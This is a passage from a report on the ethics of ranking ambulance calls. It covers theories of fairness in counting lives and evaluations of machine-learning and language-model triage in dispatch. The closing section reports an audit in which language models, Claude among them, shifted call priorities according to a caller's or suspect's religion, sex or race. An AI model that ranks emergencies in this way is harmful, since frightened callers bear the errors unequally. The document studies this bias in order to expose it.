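The calculation for A and B adds the risks of two different people and selects the option with the smaller total. Most people find this unobjectionable, but the American philosopher John Taurek rejected it. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined that he had a supply of a life-saving drug and that six people would die without it. One of them needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek denied that he ought to save the five just because there are more of them.

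Taurek supposed that the one person who needs the drug is David, someone he knows and likes, and that five others need it too. Many people would accept that he may give it to David. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that anybody would be obliged to prevent them, his liking for David should not release him from that obligation, just as it would not if the five had signed a contract for the drug. Taurek concluded that either it is wrong to save David or nobody was obliged to save the five.

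Taurek then imagined that David owned the drug, and that someone asked him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one. David might well ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies, and nobody suffers all five. If all six were strangers, Taurek thought he might toss a coin to give each of them the same chance.

The argument about friendship is weak for dispatchers, who do not own the ambulances. Taurek himself thought that an army doctor with the last of the drug must not give it to a foreign friend instead of five of the army's soldiers. A public ambulance service has similar duties to everyone it covers. But that includes all six people, so these duties do not settle which group to save, and David's question still needs an answer.

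Derek Parfit answered Taurek in 1978 that we save the larger number because each person counts for one, so more people count for more. This argument seems incomplete, since a coin toss also counts each person once. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, conceded more to Taurek. He held that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that we should save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. A toss would save three people on average, so choosing fairly would mean two more deaths on average.

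This rests on a theory of fairness that Broome developed in papers from 1984 to 1990. He defines a claim as a duty owed to the person herself, and holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Six people in equal danger have equal claims to rescue. If a rescuer cannot satisfy all six, giving each an equal chance is the nearest substitute. On this view, a service that saves five of them rather than the sixth has still treated the sixth unfairly, and it should admit this to that person's family.

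*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) points out an odd consequence of the proportional formula. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The formula counts paying them 10 and 30 as fair, but also paying them 5 and 15 and keeping the rest, because the proportions are the same. Likewise, a service that left its only free ambulance in the garage while two people with equal claims waited would be treating them in perfect proportion. Broome can condemn this on grounds other than fairness. Wintein and Heilmann think it is unfair in itself, and they put satisfying claims as fully as possible ahead of proportion.

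Their amendment rules out leaving the ambulance idle, but it does not decide between A and B. For individual claims, they count one allocation as satisfying claims more fully than another only if it gives nobody less. Sending the ambulance to A gives B less than sending it to B would, and vice versa, so neither allocation counts as satisfying claims more fully.

Fairness may favour the larger group. Saving the one gives the entire benefit to one of the six people, while saving the five gives five of them an equal benefit. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is 5/6 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Someone who rejects adding up lives could therefore still choose to save the five because that outcome is more equal. This argument depends on the choice of measure, though, because the variance is the same in both cases. It also gives little guidance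 when the groups are nearly the same size, such as 100 people and 101.

Broome's position seems the most usable for dispatch. A service makes thousands of these choices a year and cannot ignore how many people die under its rule. But it can still ask whether saving a few more lives is worth always denying the same kind of patient any chance of going first.

### Waiting, age and chance

A first-come, first-served rule requires almost no information about patients. The American Thoracic Society has defended it for intensive care beds as a "natural lottery". Persad and colleagues answer that the order of arrival is far from random, because it favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and can queue without worrying about work or children. The objection is weaker for ambulances, since anyone with a telephone can join the queue from home. It still applies to a caller who struggles to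 speak the call-taker's language, or who waits until morning because she does not want to bother anyone.

No large service could use order of arrival alone, but many combine it with urgency. Under SECAmb's exception for long-waiting Category 4 patients, 90 minutes of extra waiting can outweigh a whole category. Any rule that combines the two contains an exchange rate between waiting time and urgency, even if nobody has written it down. The points systems that allocate organs in the United States make the rate explicit by giving points for medical condition and waiting time, among other things.

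Persad and colleagues object to those systems because they consider sickest-first and first-come-first-served too flawed to include in any mixture. That seems too strict for ambulances, because a long wait is part of the harm the dispatcher is trying to prevent. It is also evidence about need, since a patient whom nobody has seen for two hours may be sicker than her category suggests.

A rule can also judge who is worst off over a whole life, giving priority to those who would otherwise die youngest. Persad and colleagues find this version much more attractive. Everyone ages, so a rule that favours the young could favour each person in turn, unlike one that favours a particular race or sex. Applied strictly, however, the rule puts a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old woman, which they think is wrong, and excludes older people altogether. They propose giving priority to younger people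 who have not yet lived a complete life, but combining this with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries.

It is doubtful how much of this should carry over to ambulances. Age might be relevant when two people will die unless help reaches them at once, but it is hard to see why a man of 30 with a broken wrist should go before a man of 70 with the same injury. Risk scores tend to favour older patients instead, because older patients are more likely to die and a score that predicts death moves them up the queue. A service that adopts such a score has therefore taken a position on age, quite possibly without discussing it.

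Lotteries are quick and hard to corrupt, but they ignore every difference between patients. They are best used to break ties, but software seldom produces an exact tie. For example, it might give two callers risks of 0.412 and 0.409 and put the first ahead. In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) discuss a related problem from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a rescuer can either save one person's life or save a different person's life and also cure a sore throat. They argue that she should toss a coin, because letting the sore throat decide would take away someone's 50 per cent chance of living for the sake of something trivial.

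The comparison with risk scores is imperfect. If faster help really improved one caller's chance of survival by 0.003 more than another's, putting that caller first would save three more lives in every thousand such choices. But the third decimal place of a predicted risk is often noise, and then a caller loses her chance of going first for no good reason. Worse, if the noise comes from a quirk of the model, the same kind of caller may lose every time. A service could avoid this by treating scores within a stated margin as equal and choosing between those callers by waiting time or by lot.

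### What the Uppsala score counts as need

The designers of a model that ranks callers must choose what it predicts, and that choice determines whose need counts. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) used records from Uppsala, a Swedish region of about 376,000 people where nurses answer emergency calls. They trained three models on cases from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on cases from 2018. The first model predicts whether the hospital will admit the patient to a ward. The second predicts critical care, defined as admission to intensive care or death in hospital, and the third predicts death from any cause within two days.

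They rescaled the three sets of predictions to the same mean and spread, then averaged them into a single score. They made one version for ambulance crews and another that uses only what the dispatch centre knows, such as the patient's age, the complaint and the answers to the scripted questions. The dispatch version also uses the priority recommended by the old rule-based system, so some of that system's judgements pass into the new score.

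Spangler and colleagues gave the three components equal weight because their relative importance "is not known". This wording suggests that further research might uncover it. But a person has to decide how much an admission matters compared with a death, and equal weighting is one possible decision.

Two invented callers show why this matters. X is an elderly woman who has fallen and will almost certainly need a hospital bed. Y has vague symptoms that sometimes precede a collapse. The figures give each prediction in standard deviations above or below the average patient's.

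| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Critical care | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Death within two days | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Score if admission has half the weight of each of the others | 0.18 | 0.48 |

X goes first if the weights are equal, and Y goes first if admission has less weight. Spangler and colleagues tested a range of weights and found that their main results held, but those results concern how well the score predicts outcomes across thousands of patients. A score can predict about equally well under two sets of weights and still put individual patients in a different order.

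Hospital admission is the most questionable component to use in ranking an ambulance queue. Hospitals admitted about half of the patients at every priority level the Uppsala nurses used. The nurses may have been unable to predict who would be admitted, or they may have thought admission had little to do with how fast an ambulance should come. Admission also depends on local practice and on whether a patient can manage at home, so someone who lives alone may need a hospital bed without needing a fast ambulance.

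Spangler and colleagues point out that a severe allergic reaction, by contrast, calls for a very fast response, but that the patient often needs little from the hospital after the crew's treatment. A score based on hospital outcomes therefore undervalues the patients whom an ambulance helps most.

Their own figures suggest this is a real problem. They worked out what would have happened in 2018 if the score alone had set priorities, with the same number of patients at each level. The share of top-priority patients who went on to need critical care would have risen from about 15 to 22 per cent. But in the lowest-priority group, the share who received some treatment or monitoring from the crew would have risen from about 61 to 75 per cent, and the share taken to hospital with lights and sirens from about 2 to 6 per cent. The score would have moved patients likely to need the hospital up the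 queue, but it would also have moved down some who needed the ambulance crew. The evidence is not conclusive, because the list of treatments includes routine steps such as placing a drip, and crews may do more for a patient whom the dispatcher has called urgent.

The critical care component reflects decisions by intensive care doctors. A frail patient whom they think intensive care would not help counts towards it only if she dies in hospital. A death in hospital on the first day enters the score twice, under both critical care and two-day mortality. The score does not weigh deaths against admissions in any simple ratio. About 52 per cent of patients were admitted and 1.2 per cent died within two days, so after the rescaling, an unusually high chance of death counts as much as an unusually high chance of admission, even though that chance of death may be only a few per cent.

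Two-day mortality is the component most exposed to the problem of A and B, though it seems the least arbitrary. It gives the highest values to people who are likely to die, including those whom no ambulance could save. It also leaves out disability and pain.

Spangler and colleagues defend combining the three outcomes by arguing that a bias in one, such as a hospital's admission habits, is unlikely to affect all three. That is a good reason to average them, but averaging cannot remove a bias they share. All three measure what happens at or after hospital, so they tend to miss patients whom the crew has already cured. The researchers acknowledge that dispatch needs other outcome measures and that nobody has agreed on which. They also advise letting staff override the score. The later MADLAD trial examined how accurately such scores work on live calls. Their accuracy, and whether they make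 more mistakes about some groups than others, are separate questions from which outcomes they should predict.

They consider it a strength that users can adjust the weights and see each component separately. A service could then publish its weights and explain its choice, which it could hardly do for the instincts of individual dispatchers.

### The nearest ambulance and the next caller

After deciding which patient to serve, the dispatcher must choose a vehicle, and that choice may affect patients who have not called yet. The obvious policy is to send the nearest free ambulance, which operations researchers call the closest-idle rule. NHS England requires dispatch software to do this for the most serious calls. The rule is easy to explain and gives the current caller the shortest wait, but it can leave a whole district without an ambulance.

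Suppose the nearest ambulance is the only one covering a town, and another could reach the caller 5 minutes later. If the nearer one leaves, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone in the town will call before it returns and wait 20 minutes longer than if it had stayed. Sending the farther ambulance delays the present caller by 5 minutes but avoids an expected delay of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes for a possible later caller. On these figures, the service should keep the nearer ambulance where it is.

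The margin is small, because the break-even probability is 25 per cent. If the true chance of a second call is 20 per cent, the expected saving falls to 4 minutes and the nearest ambulance should go. The calculation also counts every minute equally. If a minute matters more than 1.2 times as much to the present caller as to the possible later one, the nearest ambulance should again go. It should almost certainly go to a cardiac arrest, but probably stay where it is for a twisted knee.

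*Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) describes a software function called Active Area Cover, which the London Ambulance Service introduced to keep ambulances available across the city from moment to moment. Its map of incidents in 2016 shows more than one a day in some small areas and less than one a month in others. A rule that minimises the average wait would keep spare ambulances near the busy areas, so people in the quiet areas would wait longer. A service that gave priority to the worst off might hold an ambulance back for those people, even though it would spend more time idle.

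The choice of vehicle also depends on how a service measures success. Imagine two calls and a standard of 15 minutes. If the nearest ambulance goes to the first call, the waits are 6 and 16 minutes, with a mean of 11 and one late arrival. If a more distant ambulance goes, the waits are 12 and 14 minutes, with a mean of 13 and no late arrivals. A manager judged on the mean should prefer the first arrangement, and one judged on late arrivals should prefer the second. English ambulance services have both kinds of standard for Category 1 and 2 calls, so the standards do not determine which arrangement to choose. The second arrangement doubles the first caller's wait to avoid missing the standard by one minute, and it is not obvious that this is worthwhile.

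Holding an ambulance in reserve also raises an older dispute about identified and statistical lives. The present caller is a particular person, while the later caller may never exist. The rule of rescue favours the identified person, and there is some justification for this. She has asked for help and the service has taken her call, so she may have a claim that nobody else has yet. It would also be very hard to tell her that an ambulance two streets away must stay there in case someone else rings.

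But the later caller will be just as real when he rings, and he is anonymous now only because he calls second. People who did not yet know which caller they would be would have reason to prefer whichever rule gave them the shorter expected wait.

Taurek's followers, who refuse to add up harms across people, can support keeping cover, even though the case for it seems to rely on adding up small chances across people. Over 100 such dispatches, keeping cover makes 100 callers each wait 5 minutes longer and spares about 30 later callers a delay of 20 minutes each. Comparing only what each individual stands to lose sets 5 minutes against 20, which favors cover more clearly than the totals of 500 minutes against 600. This result depends on judging the policy as a whole, because in a single dispatch the caller on the line is certain to lose 5 minutes and no particular person is due to lose 20.

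### Who should choose?

Clinicians are usually proposed as the people to set priority rules, and no one can set a sensible rule without them, because they know which conditions worsen in minutes and which can safely wait. But they can't work out from that knowledge how many hospital admissions are as bad as one death, or whether a remote village should have its own ambulance. Persad and colleagues recall that in the 1940s an expert committee allocated the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, without consulting the public. Its criteria were how well the drug was likely to work and how soon the patient could return to duty. The second criterion isn't medical, and a committee of doctors is no better placed to choose it than anyone else.

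Moving the decision to another committee is not enough. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated the city's scarce dialysis machines by considering social worth and dependants as well as health, and they favoured parents and churchgoers. One critic objected that this left no place for unconventional people with kidney failure. Persad and colleagues conclude that allocation must not enforce conventional values. Any ambulance rule that rewards something other than need should be treated with the same suspicion, including SECAmb's possible upgrade for patients aboard trains.

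Elected bodies have a better claim to make these choices, because they decide how many ambulances there are and voters can remove them. But they are slow, and they may prefer a measure that produces good headlines to one that helps patients. A contract can also put a decision out of their reach before they hear of it, as Seattle's councillors found with the nurse line. Elected members could reasonably settle the large questions, such as how much longer rural residents should have to wait, and let a medical director turn the answers into thresholds.

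Either group could use surveys to learn what the public values, but majority opinion should not decide the matter. Many people endorse first come, first served for intensive care beds and organs, but Persad and colleagues reject it because they think its supporters have overlooked whom it favours. The public also tends to prefer saving younger people, and they find good arguments for that preference. They treat public opinion as evidence to test against reasons, which seems right.

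A service could do the same with its own priority rule. It might ask residents about pairs like A and B, and about the ambulance that stays behind to cover the town, and invite them to explain their answers. Those answers could depend heavily on the wording. Someone asked whether an ambulance should go first to a patient with a 30 per cent risk of death or to one with a 10 per cent risk may well choose the first patient, but may choose the second when asked which order would lead to fewer deaths. Organisers would have to show people both descriptions and ask again, because an answer based on confusing risk with benefit does not show what they value. They would also have to exclude answers based on prejudice, however popular.

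Ethical theory can help sort the answers, but it cannot replace them. Taurek and Broome disagree about whether the number of lives matters, and a service cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Theory can rule out some positions, such as leaving ambulances idle for the sake of equality, and show what would be lost by adopting others. Among the positions that remain, the public's considered preferences are a reasonable basis for deciding how to weigh one harm against another, such as an hour of pain against a small risk of death.

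Research on AI in emergency care has barely addressed this question. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers and found their ethical analysis mostly superficial, with little attention to urgency or the stakes. In these papers, researchers rarely asked patients or their families for their views. Of the seven papers that used surveys or interviews, six questioned health professionals or policymakers and one questioned parents of child patients. The review did not look for studies of rationing in general, which may be more useful.

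## Do algorithms rank emergencies better than people, and for everyone?

Models have often outperformed dispatchers on recordings of past calls. But the first randomised trial found no significant improvement, and the second found a small one that was barely statistically significant. Both trials tested older kinds of model than today's large language models, which researchers have so far tested mainly on written or simulated cases. Even a model that outperforms dispatchers on average can fail some callers more often than others.

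### Finding cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient will usually die unless someone starts chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through them, but dispatchers miss about a quarter of cases. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software would miss fewer, using recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. Of these, 918 concerned an arrest in the national registry. The model, a set of neural networks, came from Corti, which now supplies Seattle.

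The model recognised 84.1 per cent of real arrests (its sensitivity), against 72.5 per cent for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It correctly raised no alarm in 97.3 per cent of other calls (its specificity), against 98.8 per cent for the dispatchers. Over 107,689 such calls, that difference amounts to about 1,600 more false alarms from the model.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 665 | 772 |
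| Arrests missed | 253 | 146 |
| False alarms (approximate) | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| Share of alarms that were real arrests | 33% | 21% |

The model found 107 more arrests than the dispatchers and raised about 1,600 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra arrest. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only prompts the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing, but it is harder to justify if each one sends an ambulance and a doctor across the city while other patients wait. Blomberg and colleagues intended the software to prompt dispatchers, and thought it should not dispatch ambulances on its own. Their count of the dispatchers' false alarms is rough, because they found them by searching the dispatch log for terms such as CPR.

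The comparison may also overstate the model's ability if the recordings contained both sides of the conversation, because the model could then use a dispatcher's instructions to push on the patient's chest as a cue. It recognised 655 of the 665 arrests that the dispatchers had recognised, but only 117 of the 253 they had missed. Some calls are easier for everybody, which would produce the same pattern. The model also recognised arrests sooner, after a median of 44 seconds against the dispatchers' 54, so it can't just have been relying on their response. Still, the 117 arrests are the better measure of what the model could add, since it could only save some seconds on the 655 that dispatchers also recognised.

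### Alerts on live calls

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested the same model on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. When the model suspected an arrest, a computer randomly decided whether to alert the dispatcher. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, but most turned out not to be cardiac arrests. They excluded these and some others, and analysed the remaining 654 confirmed arrests. Michael Sayre, Seattle's medical director, co-authored both Copenhagen studies.

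Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 64.8 per cent of the calls with alerts and 61.9 per cent of those without, which was also not a significant difference.

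The alerts may still have had a modest benefit, since a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7. The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, which was impossible because unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests. Dispatchers did so well because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise. Across all the calls that the model processed, the dispatchers' sensitivity was 77.5 per cent and the model's was 85.0 per cent.

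Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame a lack of compliance with the alerts. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed in the alert group, and the rest about 20 seconds sooner. In hindsight, the researchers thought they should have trained staff more and that dispatchers needed more confidence in the model. They also suggested that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and so done better on the control calls, which would shrink the difference between the groups. An undersized server left a quarter of calls unanalysed, though this seems to have prolonged the trial rather than biased it.

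Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, because 82 per cent of those in their group were false. The researchers estimated that acting on every alert in both groups would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Journeys with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7 per cent. Copenhagen could perhaps have managed the extra journeys, but a service with a long queue might not be able to.

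### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish MADLAD trial tested how to choose between patients when too few ambulances were free, whereas the Copenhagen model had to detect one condition in one patient. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024 and also in Västmanland for the last six months. The two regions have about 499,000 people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. Nurses take the calls, and a separate dispatcher sends the ambulances.

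The trial covered adults who, in a nurse's judgement, needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on her screen and pressed a button. The computer then assigned the situation at random to one of two arms. In one arm, a mark showed which patient had the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was not. In the other, the computer calculated the scores but hid them. In both arms, the dispatcher spoke to the nurses before deciding. She left out situations that should be decided on something other than medical risk, such as when a patient was lying outdoors in the cold or an ambulance was much nearer to one address.

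The researchers developed the score from the Uppsala score of 2019. It now combines the chances that the crew will find something abnormal on arrival (weighted 4), drive to hospital with lights and sirens (2), and give treatment (1), and that the patient will enter a hospital ward within 72 hours or die within 30 days (1). This meets part of the objection to the older score, because what the crew finds and does now counts for far more than what the hospital decides, but the new score still predicts who is in danger rather than who would benefit most from a faster response.

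The researchers needed a measure of illness independent of the score to judge the dispatchers' choices. They used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS 2), which gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A choice was correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the most points when the crew examined them, and ties also counted as correct. Dispatchers entered 1,845 situations. The researchers excluded those in which no ambulance left before the next comparison or a patient later declined to take part, which left 1,245 situations with 2,764 patients.

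| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| First ambulance went to the sickest patient (NEWS 2) | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from pressing the button to sending the first ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Median time to dispatch, all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The odds ratio for a correct choice was 1.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, *p* = 0.047). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is only just statistically significant. The score improved the choice in about one situation in 17. Picking a patient at random would have been correct 55.7 per cent of the time, because most situations involved only two patients. Dispatchers beat chance by 6.8 percentage points unaided and by 12.6 with the score.

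That is nearly double, but the starting figure was low. Even with the score, almost a third of first ambulances did not go to the sickest patient. Spangler and colleagues suggest that NEWS 2 may not match the need for an ambulance very well, or that patients are hard to rank over the telephone, and both are probably true.

Dispatchers followed the score in 80.9 per cent of situations. In the other arm, where they did not see it, they picked the same patient only 54.0 per cent of the time, so the mark changed many decisions. If dispatchers had always followed the score, an estimated 72.2 per cent of choices would have been correct instead of 68.3. The difference comes from the 19 per cent of situations in which they chose someone else, where the score would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than they were. This estimate was not planned in advance, but it gives little support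 to the idea that overrides mostly corrected the model's mistakes. The colour of the mark made almost no difference to dispatchers, although the model was right in 78.5 per cent of situations when its confidence was high and 67.4 per cent of the others.

Dispatchers with the score sent the first ambulance after 96 seconds, compared with 202 without it, perhaps because they spent less time discussing whom to choose. This may be the more useful result, but the researchers had not planned this comparison either, and the median time to dispatch for all patients was the same in both arms.

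The committee that monitored the trial identified no safety incidents, which is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. Even if none of the 1,479 patients in the score arm came to serious harm, by a standard rule of thumb the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 500. The trial also left out the patients in greatest danger, for whom a wrong ranking would matter most. The researchers did not report separately what happened to patients who would have gone first without the score.

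There are several reasons to treat the main result with caution. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They estimated missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they report that a different random starting point can change whether the result is statistically significant. Before exclusions, there were 969 situations in the score arm and 876 in the other, perhaps because dispatchers tried again when the score was hidden. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, and the Danish trial as raising "some concerns". A second measure, based on the outcomes the model was trained to predict, favoured the score as NEWS 2 did, with 69.6 per cent correct against 63.0. The score probably helped a little, but a service shouldn't count on an improvement of exactly this size.

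### How far the other evidence goes

Few studies in this field are randomised trials. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed in September 2026, 11 built a model from past records and tested it on other records from the same source. None of the 11 tested its model on independent data, such as calls from another region. They also didn't check calibration, which means checking that about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent actually have the outcome. The reviewers rated all 11 as at high risk of bias. These studies and the mixed results of the two trials are weak evidence for changing who gets an ambulance first.

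The results also vary. In Taiwan, a model that looked for severe injuries in calls about road accidents was correct in 75.0 per cent of cases, and dispatchers were correct in 76.8 per cent. In Singapore, a model that sorted callers into three levels was correct in 60.8 per cent of cases, and call-centre specialists in 47.6 per cent. The model cut over-triage from 45.7 to 31.1 per cent but raised under-triage from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent. For every 1,000 callers, it gave too high a priority to 146 fewer people and too low a priority to 14 more. It is therefore an improvement only if under-triage is less than about ten times as bad as over-triage, and many doctors would say it is worse than that.

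Most of these studies tested older technology. The Copenhagen networks were in use by 2018. MADLAD's score uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. The score treats the nurses' notes as counts of words and pairs of words, so it loses most of the meaning that depends on the order of a story. A language model can use that order. The trials therefore don't show the limit of what current software could do.

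### Language models

Two of the studies in the review used language models that OpenAI released in 2024. In one, GPT-4o mini chose which of four ambulance requests should come first. It agreed with paramedics 76.5 per cent of the time, and 93.8 per cent of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. The other, *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o play both the caller and the dispatcher. Four physicians rated 100 of the conversations and found that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right outside agencies in 94 per cent of them and gave advice in 91 per cent. The study based its callers on hospital records and on the style of five real 911 transcripts. Simulated callers may sound upset, but they don't drop the phone or shout over background noise, so the study is better evidence that a model can follow a call protocol than that it can handle the public.

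Researchers have tested newer models mostly on written cases. According to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7 per cent of its answers about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 per cent. For high-risk cases, the rates were 8, 16 and 22 per cent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 cases, which were also invented.

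Real patients seem to be harder for models to triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with emergency physicians' decisions on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models matched the physicians in 61.7 per cent of cases. Some of the disagreements may be the physicians' mistakes, since the study treats their decisions as the correct answer. The physicians had also seen the patients, which a dispatcher never does. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that in earlier research, agreement between language models and human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the range is so wide, it is hard to generalise about language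 models.

How well a language model ranks emergencies depends heavily on what the software requires it to do. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the brief notes that telephone nurses take at the start of a call. When asked directly how urgent each case was, the models over-triaged up to 44 per cent of cases. The researchers then built a system in which the model has to pick one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and work through its questions. On a subset of the cases, this system over-triaged at most 2 per cent, against up to 50 per cent for direct questioning, and under-triage stayed low. However, the researchers work for the company that built the system, and they tested it on notes, which are tidier than calls. The approach also keeps a written guideline that the public could inspect.

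Lee and colleagues found no randomised trial of a language model in emergency dispatch. They searched up to August 2026 and left out preprints and conference papers, so they may have missed recent work. A current language model would probably extract more information from the Swedish nurses' notes than MADLAD's score did. But it could not recover what the caller never said, and nobody has yet shown that it would send the first ambulance to the right patient more often.

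### Who bears the errors?

All these figures are averages. Suppose software sorts 1,000 callers who speak the call-taker's language fluently and 1,000 who don't, and 100 patients in each group are in real danger.

| | Fluent callers | Less fluent callers |
|---|---|---|
| In danger, marked urgent | 90 | 80 |
| In danger, not marked urgent (under-triage) | 10 | 20 |
| Not in danger, marked urgent (over-triage) | 90 | 80 |
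| Not in danger, not marked urgent | 810 | 820 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The software is right about 900 callers in each group, yet it misses twice as many emergencies among the less fluent. The accuracy figures match because 10 fewer false alarms offset the 10 extra missed emergencies. Another common check, the share of callers marked urgent who are really in danger, would also miss the problem, because it is half in both groups (90 of 180 and 80 of 160). To find the difference, the service would have to follow up the callers it had *not* marked urgent and count the missed emergencies in each group. Seattle's technology officer warned of disparities like this in her 2019 memo.

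Speech recognition is one likely cause. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* describes how sirens, echoing stairwells and people interrupting each other make crews' conversations at the scene hard to transcribe. In a Brazilian study of emergency calls, the best of three systems made about 42 errors for every 100 words spoken. On simulated French calls, researchers cut one system's error rate from 24.8 to 16.1 per cent by training it further on similar calls. Since training on similar speech helped that much, systems are likely to make more errors with callers who sound different from the training data.

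There is little direct evidence on which callers the algorithms serve less well. Lee and colleagues list accent, dialect, distress, speech impairment and age as factors that may reduce accuracy, but the studies they reviewed reported patients' characteristics and languages too incompletely to show by how much. The clearest finding, on language, comes from a 2023 study of the Copenhagen model's mistakes by Stig Blomberg and others. The cardiac arrests the model missed often involved a language barrier, a misleading description of the symptoms or a report that the patient was breathing normally. Lee and colleagues' review gives no error rates for disability. A system trained on ordinary voices could easily fail when a caller's speech is slurred from an old stroke, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

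MADLAD is somewhat reassuring about age and sex, because among patients with the same risk score, neither added information about how ill they turned out to be. This resembles the check on what an urgent mark means, so it doesn't prove that the score missed sick men and sick women equally rarely. The trial also admitted only patients with a valid Swedish personal identity number, which would exclude many visitors and new arrivals, who are among the people most likely to face a language barrier.

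The first Copenhagen study published enough detail to work out how many arrests dispatchers and the model missed in different groups.

| Share of arrests missed | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Male patients | 26.7% | 14.8% |
| Female patients | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| Male callers | 28.9% | 19.5% |
| Female callers | 26.2% | 13.4% |
| Callers who could not reach the patient | 75.0% | 56.8% |

The gaps between male and female patients are small enough to be chance. The model missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers did whether the caller was a man or a woman, but the improvement was larger for women, so the gap between male and female callers grew from 2.7 points to 6.1. With this many comparisons, this gap may also be chance. If it is real, rejecting the model to keep the dispatchers' more equal results would be a poor choice, because it would mean missing more arrests in both groups.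 The service should still try to find out why the model misses more arrests when men call.

The last row covers only 44 calls, including some from people at another address who rang because a relative had phoned them in distress. Both the dispatchers and the model missed most of the arrests in this row. Callers in another building cannot see the patient, and more training on voices will not change that.

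### When the wording reveals who someone is

A model that works from text can also react to what the caller says about the people involved. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 15 pairs of invented police call transcripts in English and Mandarin. The transcripts in each pair differed in one detail, such as whether a man wore Muslim dress, whether a victim was male or female, or whether the caller described a suspect as Black. The models had to give each call one of five priorities.

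The detail moved the priority by an average of only 0.015 of a level when the call described violence in progress, but by 0.207 in the nine ambiguous scenarios. The change was not always in the direction a stereotype would suggest. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority in most models when he had left a bag in the subway, but when he was loitering near a monument, the same signs lowered the priority Claude assigned by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. Callers who had been followed home by a stranger received a lower priority on average in English if they said he was Black, so the frightened caller bears the error, whatever the model's developers were trying to correct.

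The effect of sex was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the effect of race was about half as large. A service that tested a model only in English could therefore miss a bias that affects its Mandarin-speaking callers. These details affected DeepSeek V3.2 the most and Llama 4 Maverick the least, with an eightfold difference between them. Newer versions may do better or worse, so a test is useful only if it uses the model the service plans to deploy.

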